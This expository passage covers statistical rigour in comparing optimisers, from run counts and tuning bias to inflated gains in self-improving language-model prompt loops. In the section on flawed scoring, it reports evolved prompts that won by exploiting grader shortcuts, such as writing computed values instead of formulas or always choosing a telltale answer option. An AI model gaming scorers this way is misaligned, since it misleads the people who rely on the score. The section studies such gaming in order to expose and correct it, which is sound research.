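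Tuning practices have changed least. According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), researchers should ideally tune on some Atari games and report results on others, but this has become less common, and many now use the same games for both. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still lists tuning on the final test scenarios as a common failure.

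*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) measured how results depend on the amount of tuning. On tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling motors, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the number of settings tried even after scores had begun to level off. On tasks with discrete actions, the ranking nearly settled within 10 to 25 settings, while the best score kept rising. Some of that rise may be luck, as in any curve of the highest score so far. In its own experiments, JumpStart takes the setting at the 95th percentile instead of the best and trains it with five seeds. If all settings were equally good, the 95th-percentile score among 100 settings would be about 1.6 standard deviations too high, compared with 2.5 for the maximum, so an unbiased result still requires new seeds.

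*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and makes tuning part of the method. It defines a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, the same for all data sets. To compare methods, it first collects test scores for many trained policies, then repeatedly simulates a user who has a limited number of test episodes. In each simulation, a bandit algorithm decides which policy to test next and finally picks one. This produces a curve of performance against the tuning budget, so the comparison includes the episodes needed to find good settings for an algorithm with many sensitive ones.

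## How many runs does a fair comparison need?

A thousand fresh evaluations of one returned individual give a precise estimate of its fitness, but they reveal little about the algorithm, because its next run might return a much better or worse individual.

### Evaluation noise and run-to-run spread

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation noise from run-to-run spread for systems that evolve prompts and other aids for language-model agents. The same distinction applies to any optimiser. Suppose the true fitness of the returned individuals has standard deviation τ across runs, and the evaluation noise is σ as before. A researcher makes N runs and gives each returned individual m fresh evaluations.

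1. The average of m fresh evaluations differs from the individual's true fitness by an error with variance σ²/m.
2. True fitness varies between runs with variance τ². The evaluation error is unrelated to it, so the average recorded for one run has variance τ² + σ²/m.
3. The runs are independent, so the mean over N runs has variance (τ² + σ²/m)/N.

More runs reduce both parts of the variance, but more evaluations reduce only the σ² part. With τ = 3 and σ = 4, the standard error of the algorithm's mean from a single run is at least 3 points, no matter how many times we evaluate the individual it returned.

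Treating every evaluation as a separate observation understates the standard error. Three runs with 100 evaluations each give 300 scores with a standard deviation of about 5, so the standard error appears to be 5/√300 = 0.3. The correct figure is √((9 + 0.16)/3) = 1.7, about six times as large.

Repeated evaluations of each returned individual reveal both σ² and τ², by the same calculation that gave σ² and s² from a population's scores.

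### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose two algorithms have similar spreads and get N runs each. The difference between their means then has variance 2(τ² + σ²/m)/N. A test at the 5 per cent level reports a difference between equally good algorithms one time in twenty, and to do so it needs an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. A test has 80 per cent power if it detects a real difference four times out of five. For that, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Solving for N gives

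N = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(τ² + σ²/m)/Δ² ≈ 15.7(τ² + σ²/m)/Δ².

The table applies this to τ = 3, σ = 4 and Δ = 3.4, the median lead Zeng and colleagues found in a survey of papers on self-improving agents.

| Fresh evaluations of each individual | τ² + σ²/m | Runs needed per algorithm | Chance that the worse algorithm wins if each has one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 34 | 32% |
| 4 | 13 | 18 | 25% |
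| 16 | 10 | 14 | 22% |
| Unlimited | 9 | 13 | 21% |

The first few re-evaluations are very useful, since sixteen per individual cut the number of runs from 34 to 14. After that, even unlimited evaluations save only one more run. Re-evaluation therefore can't replace runs. (The formula treats the spreads as known. Estimating them from the same runs adds about one run per algorithm.)

If one run takes as much computation as c evaluations, the total computation is lowest when m is about (σ/τ)·√c. For runs of 1,000 evaluations that is about 42, but any m from 16 to 100 needs nearly the same total.

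Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, estimated power by simulation. They recommend about 100 runs per algorithm to detect a difference of half the between-run standard deviation, 20 for one standard deviation and 5 to 10 for two. The formula gives 63, 16 and 4. Part of the gap arises because they tested no sample size between 50 runs, which gave 69 per cent power for the smallest difference, and 100, which gave 94 per cent.

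Comparing more algorithms requires more runs of each, because every extra comparison is another chance of a false positive. Five algorithms make ten pairs, so the simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent significance level by ten. In the example, this raises the number of runs needed from 14 to 24.

### What can go wrong with five runs

Two averages of five runs can look very different even when only the seeds differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' learning curves differed with a p-value of 0.0016. This example shows that such a difference can happen, but not how often, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a split that put the best five in one group would nearly always look significant.

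*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compares two algorithms that perform equally well, using five runs of each. The difference between them had a p-value of 0.031 and a 95 per cent interval of 259 to 1,564 points. When there is no real difference, a correct test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm like this one time in twenty.

When samples are small, significant results also tend to exaggerate the real difference. With five runs per algorithm and 16 evaluations per individual, the true difference of 3.4 points would be significant in about 40 per cent of experiments, and the observed difference in those experiments would average 5.3 points. If researchers publish only significant results, they introduce the same kind of selection bias as when they report only the best individual.

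### What has to be equal

Even with enough runs, a comparison is unfair if the two algorithms faced different conditions. Both need the same total number of evaluations, including re-evaluations. In reinforcement learning, Patterson and colleagues recommend fixing the number of steps rather than episodes. In their example, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while another finds the goal in 100. If the first agent then plays well in its second episode, it seems to have learned quickly, although its first episode gave it about a hundred times as much experience as the other agent's.

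The rule for choosing the returned individual can matter as much as the search. In the earlier population of 100, the winner had a true fitness of 2.2 when each individual was evaluated once and 4.2 when each was evaluated ten times. If one algorithm returns its highest single score and the other re-evaluates its finalists, a two-point difference may have nothing to do with how they search. A comparison of search methods should use the same rule for both.

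Test conditions include opponents, starting states and time limits. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on the MountainCar task with episodes cut off after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The short limit made the algorithm's average look much better and its runs look more alike, because episodes in which the agent was stuck ended early.

Equalising tuning effort is harder than equalising the number of settings tried. Patterson and colleagues compared a simple algorithm of their own, DeepQ, with a DQN that used default settings from another task. DeepQ seemed much better on LunarLander at first, but DQN improved greatly once they retuned it. They suggest comparing algorithms on tasks where the baseline's inventors have already tuned it well. Another option is to handicap one's own algorithm, for instance with a smaller network. If it still wins, the measured lead probably understates its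 advantage.

Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, object to the usual practice of tuning first and then reporting new runs of the best setting. They imagine an algorithm whose settings include every parameter of its policy. Tuning would find an excellent policy, and the reported runs would then seem to need no learning. Ordinary tuning has the same effect to a lesser degree when it finds how much exploration a task needs.

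They propose that every algorithm should have a complete definition that includes a way of setting its own parameters. Any tuning must happen inside each run and within the same budget. For existing algorithms, they drew settings at random from a fixed distribution, so each run is an independent sample of how the algorithm performs without expert help. This suits someone who can't tune for each new task, but it undervalues an algorithm for someone who can. Measuring how well an algorithm performs with tuning requires counting each complete cycle of tuning and training as one run, and τ then includes the luck of tuning. Trying 50 settings in each cycle takes at least 50 times the computation.

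### Shared seeds and test cases

Using the same random conditions for both algorithms can make a comparison more precise. If run 7 of each algorithm starts from the same difficult maze, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little. Let ρ be the correlation between paired runs. The variance of the difference between the means is then

2(1 − ρ)(τ² + σ²/m)/N.

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of runs needed, from 14 to about 7 in the example. The analysis has to use the differences within pairs, as a paired t-test does.

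Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing runs by seed, whereas Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired. The right choice depends on what the seed controls. Runs with the same seed are similar if it determines the maze, the starting population or the training data. But if a single stream of random numbers serves both the task and the algorithm, two different algorithms will soon use those numbers for different purposes, and the seed will no longer make their runs similar. Separate generators for the task and the algorithm avoid this. If ρ is close to zero, pairing has no benefit, and a paired test of a few runs is slightly less powerful than an unpaired one.

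Sharing test cases between the algorithms reduces only evaluation noise. Suppose half of σ² comes from differences in test case difficulty, which affect both algorithms equally. With one evaluation per individual, sharing the cases reduces the number of runs needed from 34 to 24. With sixteen evaluations, the number falls only from 14 to 13, because little evaluation noise is left.

A comparison still needs many different seeds because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a fixed few may favour one algorithm. Researchers also should not choose seeds for the results they give, since the seed "is not an hyperparameter", as Colas and colleagues write.

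Even with unpaired runs, testing the difference directly is better than checking whether two confidence intervals overlap. If two 95 per cent intervals of equal width just touch, the p-value is already about 0.006. Requiring a gap between them therefore takes about 1.7 times as many runs to reach the same power as the direct test.

### Means, medians and success rates

Suppose two algorithms have four runs on each of two tasks, with all scores on a common scale from 0 to 100.

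| Algorithm | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 80, 85, 90 | 59.4 | 65.0 |
| B | 45, 48, 55, 65 | 60, 65, 70, 78 | 60.8 | 61.3 |

**The interquartile mean**, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend, pools the runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. For A, this leaves 50, 60, 70 and 80, which average 65. B has the higher mean, but A has the higher interquartile mean because A's failed run is dropped.

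**The probability of improvement** is the chance that a random run of A beats a random run of B on the same task, averaged over tasks. Each task has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of runs. A wins 9 on the first task and 12 on the second, so the average is 66 per cent. The measure ignores the size of the differences, so an algorithm that always wins by a tiny margin gets 100 per cent.

**A stratified bootstrap interval** shows how much any such summary might change with other runs. One draws four runs with replacement from each task's four, so every task keeps four runs, but some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. A draw for A might give 40, 50, 50 and 70 on the first task and 0, 0, 80 and 90 on the second, with an interquartile mean of 52.5. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

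We can compare A and B by resampling the runs of both and recording the difference each time. The differences in means centre on −1.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so these runs can't show which algorithm has the higher mean.

Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few runs. Resampling understates the variance of a mean by a third on average with three runs per task, and by a tenth with ten. Agarwal and colleagues found percentile intervals reliable from about ten runs per task on the 26 games of Atari 100k, but too narrow with three. Colas and colleagues, who studied a single task at a time, advise against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs. They prefer Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal variances, and suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1 per cent, when scores are skewed.

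No method can correct for a kind of result that never appeared in the runs. When Patterson and colleagues ran DQN on PuddleWorld, about 5 per cent of the runs did very badly. A set of ten runs would include no such failure about 60 per cent of the time, and resampling those ten can't add one. About 30 runs were enough for a good estimate of DQN's average performance on PuddleWorld. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases.

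The choice of summary should follow from how someone will use the algorithm:

- The mean is right when results add up, as with profits or total output, or when rare failures are costly.
- The median describes a typical run, but nearly half the runs can fail without changing it.
- A success rate is best when a run either solves the problem or doesn't. It needs many runs, because telling 50 per cent from 70 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 91 per algorithm.
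- The interquartile mean is useful for a large set of tasks in which a few very easy or very hard ones would dominate the mean.

Patterson and colleagues warn against using the interquartile mean just because it needs fewer runs. Some of their DQN agents learned to jump off the cliff in CliffWorld every time, and the interquartile mean can drop those runs, which would hide a real defect. For someone who will run the algorithm only once, they suggest a tolerance interval, which estimates the range containing a given share of runs. For example, the lowest and highest scores of 46 runs enclose at least 90 per cent of all future runs with 95 per cent confidence.

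The statistical test should also match the summary statistic. Colas and colleagues found that the Mann–Whitney test, which researchers often use to compare medians, gave many false positives when one algorithm's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric. More runs made this worse, because the test responds to differences in the shape of the distributions as well as in their medians.

### Hundreds of runs, or a handful?

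Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reliable rankings often require more computation than researchers have available. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks and treated the results as the ground truth. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies from these results at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm on each task.

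At 100 runs with equal weights for all tasks, the 95 per cent intervals for overall performance were still 0.15 wide on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. The width was 0.18 with weights designed so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weighting favoured it. Depending on the weighting, it took between 10 and 100 runs for the intervals to contain the true values as often as they should. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs unless it was clearly ahead. Fewer algorithms or more tasks usually made this easier.

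Jordan and colleagues need this many runs partly because their standard is strict. They count two algorithms as indistinguishable if their intervals overlap, which takes more runs than testing the difference directly. They also correct for all 112 combinations of algorithm and task, so only about two of their 10,000 bootstrap samples lie beyond each end of an interval. But even a less strict test would need many runs to detect a small difference, because N grows with 1/Δ². In the earlier example, detecting a difference of 0.5 points instead of 3.4 would take 628 runs per algorithm, even with sixteen evaluations per individual.

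As an alternative, they propose "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In one, they compared ways of exploring a small grid of rooms. Some agents got a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and others restarted from places they had rarely visited. Restarting improved the agents' behavior across the whole grid, not just along their usual route, but no method came close to the best possible values everywhere. A benchmark score would not have shown either result. Of the 144 papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 91 per cent contained benchmark comparisons and 35 per cent contained scientific tests. They would still use benchmarks to check that an idea works outside controlled conditions.

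Their own experiment used 100 runs per method, so scientific testing still requires repetition. It saves computation mainly because small tasks need little of it and researchers can choose questions with large, visible effects. For very large systems, they suggest pausing a single run, briefly trying different exploration methods from that point, and resetting the run after each one. This can show how a method affects one learner, but choosing between two finished algorithms still requires a comparison over many runs.

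Agarwal and colleagues address the same problem but argue that three to ten runs per task can be enough if papers report intervals instead of single numbers. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time, so requiring 100 runs per game would exclude most research groups. Their own data suggested, however, that reliable medians on Atari 100k would take 50 to 100 runs. They advise against significance tests, because a non-significant result doesn't show that two algorithms perform equally well.

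The two positions are closer than they seem, because a few runs per task can add up to many runs. Five runs on each of 26 games make 130 per algorithm. If every game had the same spreads and difference as the earlier example, three runs on each of five games would be enough to detect the average difference. They would not be enough to show which algorithm is better on any one game. They also would not settle which is better on new games, because the advantage may vary from game to game, and only testing on more games reduces that uncertainty.

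If the interval for a difference includes zero, a few runs have not established a ranking, and reporting the interval shows this. Agarwal and colleagues would publish such a result with its uncertainty, while Jordan and colleagues would present it as an example of what the algorithms can do and use the remaining computation to investigate why they behave as they do.

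## How much of the improvement reported by self-improving language-model systems is real?

Many developers now let language models improve the systems they run in. A model called the proposer writes a new version of a prompt, a skill (a page of advice for some kind of task) or the program that controls an agent. The system scores the new version on a small set of tasks, keeps it if it beats the current version, called the incumbent, and repeats the cycle. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so this is an evolutionary search in which a language model supplies the variation.

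Self-improving systems often use the same score to decide what to keep and to log progress. Suppose a prompt gets 60 per cent of questions right and the system writes four rewrites that are exactly as good. If it tests all five on 16 questions and their results are independent, at least one rewrite scores higher than the original 73 per cent of the time, and the best rewrite's score averages 72 per cent.

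### A pre-registered test

Hu and Tang (2026) measured this error in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* by letting small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four of its mistakes, and produced four rewrites. The best rewrite replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection items. Hu and Tang used the same selection items for all 20 generations and estimated true accuracy on 600 held-out items. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

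Hu and Tang wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs. They took the mistakes shown to the proposer from a separate pool, so that changing the number of selection items changed only the accuracy of the scores. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Same, 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
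|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On Banking77 with 16 items, the recorded score rose by 12.5 points during the search while held-out accuracy fell slightly, so none of the reported improvement was real. On TREC, much of the improvement was real, and more accurate scores led to better instructions.

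The real gains came mostly from early rewrites of a very poor starting prompt, which for TREC was "Classify the question." In separate runs where Hu and Tang tested every rewrite on held-out items, only 4 to 39 per cent of rewrites after the first generation improved on the incumbent. With Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, the entire gain came from the first generation on average. Hu and Tang also wrote a 141-word instruction by hand that defined the TREC labels. It raised the 7B model's accuracy by 17 points, nearly as much as the 20 points from the best loops, but hardly helped the 1.5B model.

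When most rewrites are harmful, accepting only apparent improvements adds to the bias. Suppose every rewrite is truly 10 points worse than the incumbent, and the measured difference has a standard error of 10 points. A single rewrite will look better than the incumbent 16 per cent of the time. When it does, it will look about 5 points better on average, an overestimate of 15 points.

Hu and Tang's model includes this effect but otherwise resembles the normal model used earlier. They took the spread of true effects from a pilot study and predicted how much the measured gains of changes accepted in the first generation would exceed the true gains. With 16 items, they predicted 9.0 points and observed an average of 9.1. The close match is partly luck, since the prediction was 4 points too high for the small model on TREC and 6 points too low on Banking77.

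### The same gap in two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang also tested two widely available optimisers. GEPA evolves a prompt by having a model reflect on failures, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions, also by validation score. For both, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the proposals. The table compares gains in validation score with gains on held-out items, averaged over five runs.

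| Optimiser and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
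| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The strong prompts came from earlier GEPA runs, so there was little left to improve, but GEPA's scores on a 16-item validation set rose by 25 points. GEPA's validation score is therefore a poor measure of progress when the validation set is small. These figures don't show that GEPA's published gains are wrong, because its developers reported accuracy on separate test sets.

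GEPA's real gains didn't grow with the size of the validation set. GEPA had the same number of evaluations for both set sizes, so it could test far fewer prompts with the 256-item set and had found only three candidates after 1,000 evaluations. MIPROv2 scored 24 trials on the full validation set, whatever its size. The larger set nearly doubled MIPROv2's real gain on TREC but required 16 times as many evaluations.

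### Does a lucky incumbent block later improvements?

Hu and Tang suspect that reused test items cause what they call lock-in. Suppose an incumbent with a true accuracy of 60 per cent got 12 of 16 items right, a score of 75 per cent. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65 per cent must get at least 13 right to replace it, which happens about 13 per cent of the time. The chance is higher if the 16 items also happen to suit the rewrite, which makes the strength of lock-in hard to predict.

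Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 items, changes accepted against a previously selected incumbent overstated their gains by 5.2 points, whereas the model predicts 9.7 points for fresh items. One would expect this gap if a lucky incumbent makes acceptance harder. It isn't clear that lock-in prevented any real improvements, because most of the late rewrites that seemed better on held-out items were ahead by less than the standard error.

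Lock-in, where an incumbent carries a lucky score forward, may even help. In a small exploratory experiment on TREC with 64 items, Hu and Tang prevented it by drawing new selection items in every generation. The system accepted twice as many changes but gained only 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when it reused the items. Antipov and Doerr's proofs for simple evolutionary algorithms are consistent with this, since an old lucky score gives a good parent a protective margin in those algorithms. The experiment is weak evidence, though, because it had only three runs of each version.

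### Correcting the reported gain

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the real gain averaged 6.2 points, and the reported gain was too high by an average of 10.8 points. Hu and Tang tried two corrections. Shrinkage uses the scores already in the log, while an audit scores the starting instruction and the incumbent on items not used for selection.

| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error | Typical size of the error |
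|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the system | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The typical size is the root-mean-square error, in points. Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average bias, but only because errors in different settings cancelled. In individual settings, the average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage corrected too little on Banking77 and GSM8K, where repeated selection on the same items had raised the scores of all the rewrites.

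The 64-item audit is unbiased and needs only a tenth as many evaluations as the search. It serves the same purpose as the separate item pool in SIREN. But a single audit is typically off by about 6 points, which is as large as the average real gain, so it often can't show whether a particular system improved. According to Hu and Tang, reliably detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

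### Agents on Terminal-Bench

Zeng and colleagues studied agents that use tools over many steps, a more complex case than prompts for classifying questions. They completed 1,030 independent runs across seven evolution methods, six models and four benchmarks, and tested the resulting prompts, skills and agent programs more than two million times.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they solve by typing commands into a computer. A re-evaluation on this benchmark covered every version that GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, which evolves a skill, had kept during their runs. The search had given each version one attempt at each of 18 tasks, and the re-evaluation gave it eight attempts at each. The search had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the re-evaluation the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points, so the searches had made essentially no progress. The true fitness of the final versions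 also varied between runs of the same method, with a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points.

This re-evaluation used the same 18 tasks, so the gains that disappeared were due to luck in individual attempts. Hu and Tang's models gave nearly the same answer whenever they saw the same question, so rescoring them on the 16 selection items would have reproduced the inflated score, and new questions were needed to reveal the error.

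Zeng and colleagues then asked whether the proposer or the selection was at fault. They had a model write 100 skills, gave each one many attempts at 11 tasks, and applied various selection rules to the first attempt only. Choosing by score picked the better of two skills 49.7 per cent of the time. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better, at 45 to 49 per cent. This was a harsh test because skills were compared on one task at a time, so each score was a single pass or fail and many pairs tied. A real search adds up results over several tasks and should do somewhat better, although in the re-evaluated runs 18 tasks with one attempt each weren't enough.

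The evidence that good skills were available is weaker than the paper suggests. In a separate pool of 100 skills, the best one solved 57.5 per cent of attempts, compared with an average of 49.2. But with only 160 attempts per skill, a standard error of 3.3 points is plausible, and the best of 100 equally good skills would then lead the average by just as much. A stronger comparison picked the best skill separately for each task and simulated what luck alone would produce. The real skills beat the simulated ones by 3.4 points, so some were truly better, but the difference is small and hard to detect.

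Testing each candidate more times seems to help. When SkillOpt-Lite averaged 16 attempts at each validation task instead of using one, its average final test score rose from 61.4 to 64.4 per cent. With single attempts, an ordinary skill sometimes scored as high as 80 per cent by luck, and no later skill could beat it, so the search stalled within four rounds. This lock-in seems to have hurt the results, unlike in Hu and Tang's small TREC experiment. Avoiding it took 16 times as many validation attempts.

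### One run per method

If researchers run each method once and test the result once, they may also rank the methods wrongly. Zeng and colleagues simulated this by drawing one run and one evaluation at random for each of four methods that evolve text. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the method with the best average came first 73 per cent of the time. The figure was 67 per cent on SpreadsheetBench, 51 per cent on OfficeQA and 33 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Picking one of the four methods at random would identify the best one 25 per cent of the time.

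The figure for Terminal-Bench is low partly because the methods differed so little. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of the four methods beat the unevolved agent by only about a point. Choosing the wrong method would therefore make little difference to a user's results, but a single run would provide almost no evidence about which method is best.

Published papers usually give no more evidence than this. Zeng and colleagues surveyed the main tables of nine papers on agent evolution, which contain 171 comparisons of a new method with a competing one. None came with an error bar or other measure of variance, and only six averaged more than one evolution run. The sample-size formula in the previous section implies that detecting the median lead of 3.4 points would take about 23 runs per method on Terminal-Bench and five on SpreadsheetBench.

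### Large gains from flawed scoring

Some reported gains are far too large to be luck. On several benchmarks, Zeng and colleagues found gains of 10 to 40 points that persisted over repeated evaluations. They audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks with three models and found that most came from shortcuts in the scoring.

| Benchmark | Flaw in the scoring | Gain with original scoring | Gain after repair |
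|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | Cells containing formulas count as empty | 29 to 38 | 6 to 7 |
| AIME 2025 | Only a bare whole number counts as an answer | −1 to 55 | 0 to 3 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | One answer option is correct whenever it appears | 27 to 37 | −2 to 0 |
| DocVQA | The answer must match the expected text almost exactly | 14 to 21 | −1 to 0 |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers in other words count as wrong | 7 to 23 | 5 to 8 |

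AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 11.5 per cent with its original prompt and 51 per cent with the evolved one. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the scoring, it scored 80 per cent with the original prompt. The model could already solve most of the problems, and the evolved prompt had mainly led it to write its answers in the form the scoring program accepted.

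Each question in LiveMathematicianBench asks which of five statements is the strongest that can be proved. In 85 of the 177 questions, one option states that another option is true but a stronger result can be proved, and this option is always the right answer. The evolved skill included an instruction to prefer this option, and its entire gain came from those 85 questions.

To see how much of each gain a single rule could explain, Zeng and colleagues added one sentence to the original prompt. For SpreadsheetBench, they told the model to write computed values instead of formulas. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the added sentence reproduced a median of 90 per cent of the gain. They chose each sentence after reading the evolved prompts, so this shows that one rule is enough to get most of the gain, but the prompts may also have contained other useful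 content. Repairing the scoring, a more direct test, cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Fresh evaluations can't expose such a shortcut, because they estimate the expected score under the scoring rules in use, and the evolved prompt really does score better under those rules. Testing it on a thousand new problems will give the same high score if the scoring program has the same flaw. To find the flaw, someone has to read the evolved prompt and its answers, or score the answers in another way.

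A noisy search also finds a shortcut more easily than an ordinary improvement. Writing values instead of formulas raised SpreadsheetBench scores by about 30 points under the original scoring, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found this shortcut. After the scoring was repaired, the shortcut still added about 6 points because the program used for recalculation couldn't evaluate some formulas. But on 39 validation tasks, 6 points is only two or three extra successes, and 2 of 12 new runs produced a skill that kept the shortcut.

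Some large gains were real. On HotpotQA, GEPA improved how the model searched for supporting articles, and 5 to 8 points of the gain remained after the repair. On ALFWorld, two methods that evolve the agent's own program raised success rates by 16 to 32 points for two of the models. The original agent kept only its last two steps in memory, and changing that setting alone produced a gain of 29 points. The change was useful, but it fixed a bad configuration that a person could have corrected in a minute.

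### Would stricter acceptance rules help?

If luck causes a system to accept bad changes, a natural remedy is to demand stronger evidence. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, argues that keeping every change that raises the score amounts to running hundreds of uncorrected significance tests on the same data. The proposed alternative is a betting test:

1. Give the incumbent and the new prompt the same questions, and ignore every question that both get right or both get wrong.
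2. Start with a stake of 1 and bet half of it on the new prompt at each remaining question. The stake grows by half if the new prompt is the one that got the question right, and halves otherwise.
3. Accept the new prompt as soon as the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the questions run out first.

If the new prompt is no better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The system can therefore check the stake after every question and stop early without raising the chance of a false acceptance above 5 per cent. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could still accept about five of them.

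ZayxShawn tested the rule on Qwen2.5 models with 40 selection questions. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by 57 to 74 percentage points. Greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score, removed the instruction, but 30 to 42 per cent of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on 120 separate questions. PACE accepted only the change that removed the instruction. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, nearly all useless, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost nothing.

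Those experiments favour cautious acceptance, because the available improvement was either very large or absent. When a smaller improvement of 18 points was available, PACE gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained all 18. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in the main experiments, so most of the benefit came from requiring strong evidence rather than from the betting method.

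Hu and Tang found no benefit from stricter rules over whole runs. They compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives, using 16 selection items:

- **McNemar's test**, a standard paired significance test, accepted only three changes in 32 runs. It gave up 7 points of real gain with the small model on TREC and 12 with the larger one.
- **Select-then-confirm** chooses a rewrite on half of the items and accepts it if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. Its final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than that of greedy acceptance, a difference that could be chance.
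- **A Bayesian rule** accepts a change if its expected true effect is positive, given what a pilot study found about typical rewrites. It ended 2.1 points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.3 to +0.1.

The tests of PACE itself covered only single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02, mainly because PACE hardly ever accepts anything with so few items. Even without a loss, the stake takes eight wins to reach 20. With 128 items, greedy acceptance raised accuracy by an average of 0.50 points per decision and PACE by 0.43.

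The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because ZayxShawn mostly counts bad changes, while Hu and Tang mostly measure final accuracy. In Hu and Tang's runs with the 7B model on TREC and 256 items, greedy acceptance made 54 changes, of which 16 were harmful, but only three lowered accuracy by more than 1.8 points, and the runs still gained 20 points on average. Refusing a large early improvement lowers final accuracy far more than accepting several slightly harmful changes. If a prompt is already good and each change carries some risk, a cautious method like PACE makes more sense. In exploratory runs on Banking77, Hu and Tang saw signs of the decline that ZayxShawn reports, but it didn't recur in the pre-registered runs.

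### Programs with exact scores

As with exact payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, there is no selection bias when a language model evolves a program whose output a computer can check exactly. For example, a program might try to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If the circles fit without overlapping, the sum is correct, and checking the same packing again will give the same result.

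In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied nine mathematical problems with exact scores, and the reported results were accurate. To study noisy scores, they searched for agent programs that answer competition mathematics questions with GPT-4.1-nano, and scored each candidate on about 90 answers. The programs found by three search methods, one of them simple random sampling, scored more than 10 points lower on a later year's test than on the validation questions. A hand-written program that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer lost about 5 points, probably because the later questions were harder, and it beat all the evolved programs on the test.

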